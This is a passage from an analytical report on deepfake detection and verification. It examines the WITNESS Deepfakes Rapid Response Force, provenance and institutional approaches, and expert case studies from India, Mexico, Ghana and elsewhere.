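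Raza makes a strong case against business as usual but a weaker one against detection equity. Raza wants detection research redirected towards phone calls, intimate images and messaging apps, which fits Gregory's complaint that existing detectors suit other users and material. The election test is also demanding, since a fake can endanger an activist without changing who wins. Raza's tally of harms doesn't separately count real footage dismissed as fake, the problem that most concerns Gregory. Raza acknowledges that the incident data lean towards English-speaking and Western countries, while Gregory says the need is greatest elsewhere.

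Funders should be careful about paying for wider access to existing detectors. Licences for detectors trained on celebrity faces, for example, would give newsrooms tools built for a different job.

#### Institutions

*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) favours improving institutional safeguards over digital ones. In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) discuss how law, policy and institutions could support a "less technology-centric approach". One reason for this approach, given in Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever*, is that showing a video is fake has little effect if people ignore the finding or distrust whoever announced it.

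Detectors do have this limit. If a government's supporters distrust a newspaper, a better detector will not persuade them. But the focus groups made much the same point when they asked who the trusted intermediaries were, and Gregory's request for training is partly a request to strengthen local newsrooms. Those newsrooms are institutions too, and they can lose trust by endorsing a fake or rejecting real evidence. In Myanmar, the state itself released the disputed video, so people could not get a neutral answer from official institutions. Independent institutions would have needed some way to examine the file.

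#### Provenance

A funder could instead support provenance, meaning signed records of where media came from. Checking a signature is easier than looking for traces of AI, so signed records avoid much of the contest with forgers. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya suggest that app stores could require AI media tools to mark their output, which would catch most casual users but not a well-resourced state.

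Gregory supports work on provenance, and in an interview with Carnegie Council he stressed the importance of watermarking, which embeds a signal of origin in the file itself. But he thinks provenance and detection depend on each other, and the practical limits of provenance support his view. Messaging apps can damage or remove the signals when they re-encode a file. Makers of abusive images have no reason to add them, and a live scam call carries no signature to check. anlen and Wojciak think uneven adoption and digital divides rule out universal coverage. Detailed records could also endanger journalists and rights defenders by revealing who filmed something. Someone has to assess the files without records, which probably include much of the footage that reaches fact-checkers through messaging apps.

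#### WITNESS's comment to the Oversight Board

WITNESS has itself described the limits of detection. In May 2026 it advised the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, on a case about an AI-generated video of a Hungarian politician. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) argues that labelling or detecting single items is not enough, because many campaigns work through volume and repetition. In one example, the official account of the ruling party, Fidesz, posted a video of a girl mourning a father sent to fight in Ukraine. The caption admitted that the video might be AI, so a detector could have added little to what viewers already knew from the post.

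WITNESS asked platforms to adopt provenance more widely, label content consistently, and pay attention to coordinated networks and to detectors' weaknesses in under-resourced languages. This is compatible with Gregory's argument, because a platform handling thousands of propaganda videos has a different task from a journalist checking one disputed recording. But that difference limits what wider access to detectors can achieve in an election.

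The same comment reports that about a third of the cases sent to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force were authentic media that politicians or confused viewers had called AI-generated. That share covers only disputed files, but detection may still help in disputes of this kind. The best investment depends on the files a newsroom receives. A newsroom that mostly receives old footage with new captions would gain more from reverse video search than from a detector. In 2025 the Force examined alleged leaked phone calls connected with elections in Bolivia and Iraq. Recordings like these often have no earlier copy to find and no signed record to check, and if the detector handles the language badly, the newsroom needs an expert.

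## Who examines a suspected deepfake when the tools cannot settle it?

A court can order a forensic examination of a disputed recording, but a reporter on deadline often has nobody to ask about a leaked phone call. In a 2021 post for WITNESS, Gregory called for a standing group of forensic experts who would take such cases from journalists and civil society, outside the police and courts. The group would also examine claims that real footage was fake.

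One model Gregory mentioned was the International Media Authenticity Council, proposed by Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. Gregory named the council but did not describe its design, including who would appoint its members, pay them and choose their cases. WITNESS later started a less formal group, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, in March 2023. It is a network of volunteer experts, with WITNESS as the go-between.

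### How the Force handles a case

Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders can submit a file to the Force if they suspect it is a deepfake, or if somebody has dismissed it as one. Newsrooms apply through an online form, according to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). shirin anlen, who managed the Force, told GIJN that it mostly worked with fact-checkers and local journalists who had little access to detection tools. It was less likely to help the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*, which have their own investigators.

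The Force focuses on files that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights, according to WITNESS's page *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*. *Expression of interest*, WITNESS's form for people who want to join, adds that the Force takes some of the most difficult cases. WITNESS doesn't explain on either page how it ranks requests when it has more than it can handle, so outsiders can't check whether similar cases from different countries have the same chance of being examined.

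In the published cases, several teams examine the file separately. The Force had 15 teams in 2024, with about 40 experts from research institutions and companies. Some specialise in audio, video or images, and others know the local context. They donate their time and the use of their detection models. According to anlen and Wojciak, some decline files whose quality is too poor for a reliable answer.

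When detection tools give conflicting results, the experts look for other evidence. WITNESS describes no vote or formula for reconciling the results. After detectors gave conflicting results on a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier, the teams traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used other image analysis tools, then concluded that the photograph was authentic. In another case, human reviewers recognised that a detector had wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president.

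Some of this work goes well beyond what a newsroom could do. To test an alleged recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team cloned his voice with AI and compared the clone with the file, according to Wojciak and anlen. In a case about the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of the speech and helped confirm that the recording was real.

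WITNESS then explains the experts' findings to the journalist, including anything that may have made the results less reliable, such as background noise. anlen told GIJN that the Force shares as much of the analysis as it can and that journalists can do what they like with it, which leaves the newsroom to decide what to publish.

### Size and caseload

In its pilot year the Force analysed dozens of clips and chose six high-impact cases for deep investigation, four of them audio. WITNESS (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Force had worked on elections in countries including Ghana, India, Georgia, Bolivia, Mexico, the Philippines, Indonesia and the United States. On its page about the Force, WITNESS promises "timely" analysis and links to published cases, but gives no total caseload or response times. A fact-checker two days from an election would need to know the usual wait before deciding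 whether to apply.

On 24 September 2026 WITNESS announced a Force for Brazil, its first for a single region, which brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts with WITNESS staff, according to the organisation's *Reality Check*. Brazil was due to hold elections in October. Earlier that year the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates. Together, the videos had millions of views.

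### What the experts found in India and Mexico

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, a leader of India's ruling party in the state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings said to be of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, a member of a rival party. In the first, a noisy clip of 26 seconds, a voice accused members of the minister's own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. The second was 56 seconds long and much clearer, and in it the speaker criticised his party and praised Annamalai's. Thiagarajan called the first clip machine-generated and blamed a "blackmail gang" for the second.

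The news site Rest of World sent both clips to the Force, which arranged three independent tests. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) gives each team's reasoning:

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a company | Human listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
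| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of the minister's real speech | Matched at first, then drifted away, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a company | Its own detectors and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The agreement on the second clip is good evidence because the teams did not all rely on the same clues. The Naples researchers measured how much the voice differed from known recordings of Thiagarajan, while Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion, which speech generators handled badly. The Naples method also helps to rule out an impersonator, which a search for traces of AI does not.

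DeepMedia's chief executive argued that text-to-speech systems of the time could hardly produce English with a southern Indian accent at that quality. But an expert would need to test current generators before reusing that argument today.

The experts did not settle the dispute over the first clip. Reality Defender interpreted lost words as a sign of voice conversion, while the Naples team thought noise might explain the mismatch it found. Thiagarajan had published his own analysis, which treated the distortions as proof of a deepfake. Rest of World handled this well by printing the disagreement, which a single averaged score would have hidden.

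The Mexican case had a clearer outcome than the Tamil Nadu one. Public detectors disagreed about a picture of President López Obrador with El Chapo, but the Force's teams used more advanced tools and found conclusively that it had been manipulated. This supports Gregory's view that access to the right experts can matter more than access to another public detector. However, the case was fairly favourable for experts because an original existed to compare with the altered picture, which was not true of the Tamil Nadu clips.

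### Why a real video is hard to prove real

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice-president, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged the country's forests and rivers, so the promise caused an outcry. His campaign team said the video had been doctored.

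Journalists first tried to settle the matter themselves, as Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) describe. The Ghanaian broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters to translate what the interpreter on stage with the candidate had signed, but their translations differed. Reporters then compared several videos of the speech from different angles and found the same words in each. The campaign did not withdraw its claim, and the newsrooms lacked the tools for a forensic examination, so they turned to the Force.

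Four expert teams found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two of them ran detectors, which also found none. The experts relied mainly on the content of the footage, and all four teams noted that AI could not yet generate a full-body deepfake from several angles with synchronized lips, sound and hand movements.

An examiner needs only one convincing trace to show that a file was altered, but to show that it wasn't, they would have to rule out every method of alteration, including methods that are new to the detector. The second task is inherently more difficult, according to anlen and Wojciak, and a clean result can be much weaker evidence than a trace of alteration.

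Suppose a newsroom has 100 disputed clips, half of them fake, and uses BitMind's video detector, which caught 58% of fakes and cleared 86% of real clips. It would flag 29 fakes and 7 real clips, so about four in five flagged clips would be fake. But it would clear 21 fakes along with 43 real clips, so about a third of the cleared clips would be fake, and a politician could plausibly claim that any one of them was a fake the tool had missed.

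The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a newer test in which detectors recognised real images more reliably than fake ones and also did well on real video. This helps people with genuine footage, because the tools will wrongly flag fewer real files. But a tool that recognises real files better than fakes can still leave a case unsettled, because its "real" verdicts are weaker evidence than its "fake" verdicts.

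Experts therefore gather positive evidence that a real video is authentic. In Ghana the strongest evidence was the separate recordings, since a forger would have had to alter all of them consistently. The argument about what AI could not do was useful in 2024 but would soon be out of date. By the end of 2025, Wojciak and anlen were describing video generators that produced long, coherent scenes with synchronised speech and movement.

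Opoku Prempeh's camp fell silent after the findings, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah. The silence fits their view that he had tried to disown a real speech, but it can't show how many voters changed their minds.

### Other places to take a case

GIJN advises reporters to build their own list of contacts at university forensic laboratories and companies such as Reality Defender and DeepMedia. This can work for a newsroom with time and a recognised name, but it also recreates the inequality Gregory objects to, because a small outlet is less likely to get an answer from a busy expert.

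In February 2024, Meta and the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, announced a WhatsApp tipline for the public to send suspect audio and video to a new Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The unit has Meta's support and accepts files from anyone, whereas the Force relies on donated expertise and serves journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups in many countries. The Indian unit can therefore learn of a rumour before any newsroom does. But Meta's apps carry many such rumours, so the unit's independence is open to question. The Force's response times are not published, so it is unclear which of the two is faster.

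Software can process far more files than either kind of expert panel. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built the detector Itisaar, told Decode journalist Rebelo that it had processed about 800 to 1,000 deepfakes in three months. Vatsa had expected many more and thought sophisticated deepfakes were still relatively uncommon. The Force's pilot handled dozens of clips in a year, but having several teams investigate a clip takes much more work than running it through software.

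### Few experts and late answers

Forty volunteers cannot examine every suspicious file on the internet, and Gregory's comments suggest they don't need to. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he said that "99% of the time" people will not need to care that something is AI-made, because it is entertainment or everyday communication. The number is a guess, but the point is sound, so a service like this should save its experts for files that could do serious harm. WITNESS still faces hard choices during an election, when several such files can arrive in the same week.

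A bigger weakness is that expert findings can come too late. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake recording of an opposition leader and a journalist, Monika Tódová, discussing how to rig the vote. It appeared just before a legally required two-day silence on campaigning, which limited what the media could say in reply. An expert finding a week later would have corrected the record, but only after people had voted. In the Tamil Nadu case, Thiagarajan was no longer finance minister when Rest of World published the results, though the publication date does not show how long the experts took.

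WITNESS says its Brazilian Force is meant to work in real time and detect manipulated media before it can distort the election. Local partners could save time on translation and context. The best available test of this idea would be whether they did so in October, which would require figures for how long each case took.

The Force also examined footage for a Human Rights Watch investigation of soldiers mutilating a body in Burkina Faso. Speed matters less in such work, because a careful answer can still help weeks later.

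In 36% of cases, the Force got no reliable result, sometimes even with some of the most advanced tools available to it. In 2025, Gregory told an audience in Geneva about an unresolved walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, in which a military leader seemed to call for bombing civilians. When a result is inconclusive, WITNESS tells the journalist why. This is honest and can stop a newsroom from publishing a false verdict, but an inconclusive result may be enough for a politician who wants to cast doubt on a real recording.

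### Who pays, and who believes the verdict?

Volunteers can leave, and companies can withdraw their tools. When WITNESS invited new members, it acknowledged that any expansion would depend on its resources and its partners' capacity. anlen and Wojciak ask governments and large companies for secure, long-term funding for detection. That funding would reduce the risk if it also paid for experts' time.

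Another problem is that commercial partners have a conflict of interest. DeepMedia and Reality Defender sell detection, so they benefit from the publicity of a widely reported case and look better when their results are confident than when they are inconclusive. Using several teams partly guards against this, and in India DeepMedia did admit that it could not reach a conclusion about the first clip. Neither Gregory nor WITNESS appears to have published rules on such conflicts.

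Local audiences may also ask why they should believe an organisation with its headquarters in New York. A hostile government that disliked a finding could easily point out that the US Department of Defense was using DeepMedia's detectors in 2023. The focus groups' distrust of intermediaries applies to WITNESS as much as to a national broadcaster. Distance can affect accuracy too. Experts told WITNESS several times that they did not know the local language or context and had to rely on their tools alone.

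The Force gives its analysis to local newsrooms, which present the findings to their own audiences. The Brazilian version also brings in local experts. But a trusted messenger needs to show people more than a verdict. In Ghana, many media outlets stamped false graphics "FAKE NEWS", and partisans soon began putting the same stamp on stories they disliked, whether true or not. GHOne responded by attaching recordings of what politicians had actually said, so people could listen for themselves.

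### Can the experts keep up?

Hany Farid, one of the best-known researchers in media forensics, said in July 2026 that deepfakes could now evade tools he had created and that he no longer trusted his own eyes to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). In October he estimated that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, CBS News reported in *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

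The July statement seriously challenges any plan that sends hard cases to experts. If the experts can't see the difference and their software misses it, escalating a case to them only delays the uncertainty. But Farid was describing his experience and did not give an error rate. Some tools also still did well in the Star's test, at least on audio. Sensity and Resemble.ai identified AI-made voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration, and they recognised the real voices too.

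His October estimate is a stronger argument for selecting cases carefully than for adding examiners. If it is even roughly right, no panel could review more than a tiny share of the fakes, and most may not need review.

Neither Gregory nor WITNESS appears to have replied to Farid directly. Wojciak and anlen had argued in December 2025 that human expertise is the "backbone" of detection. That seems to conflict with Farid's distrust of his own eyes, though less so if expertise means more than looking closely. The Naples team had 50 minutes of reference speech, the reporters in Ghana had several recordings of one event, and the linguist in the Morales case could judge the rhythm and grammar of spoken Spanish. Better generators will weaken some of these checks, probably starting with voice comparison. A forger would find it much harder to supply matching footage from the phones of strangers in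 a crowd.
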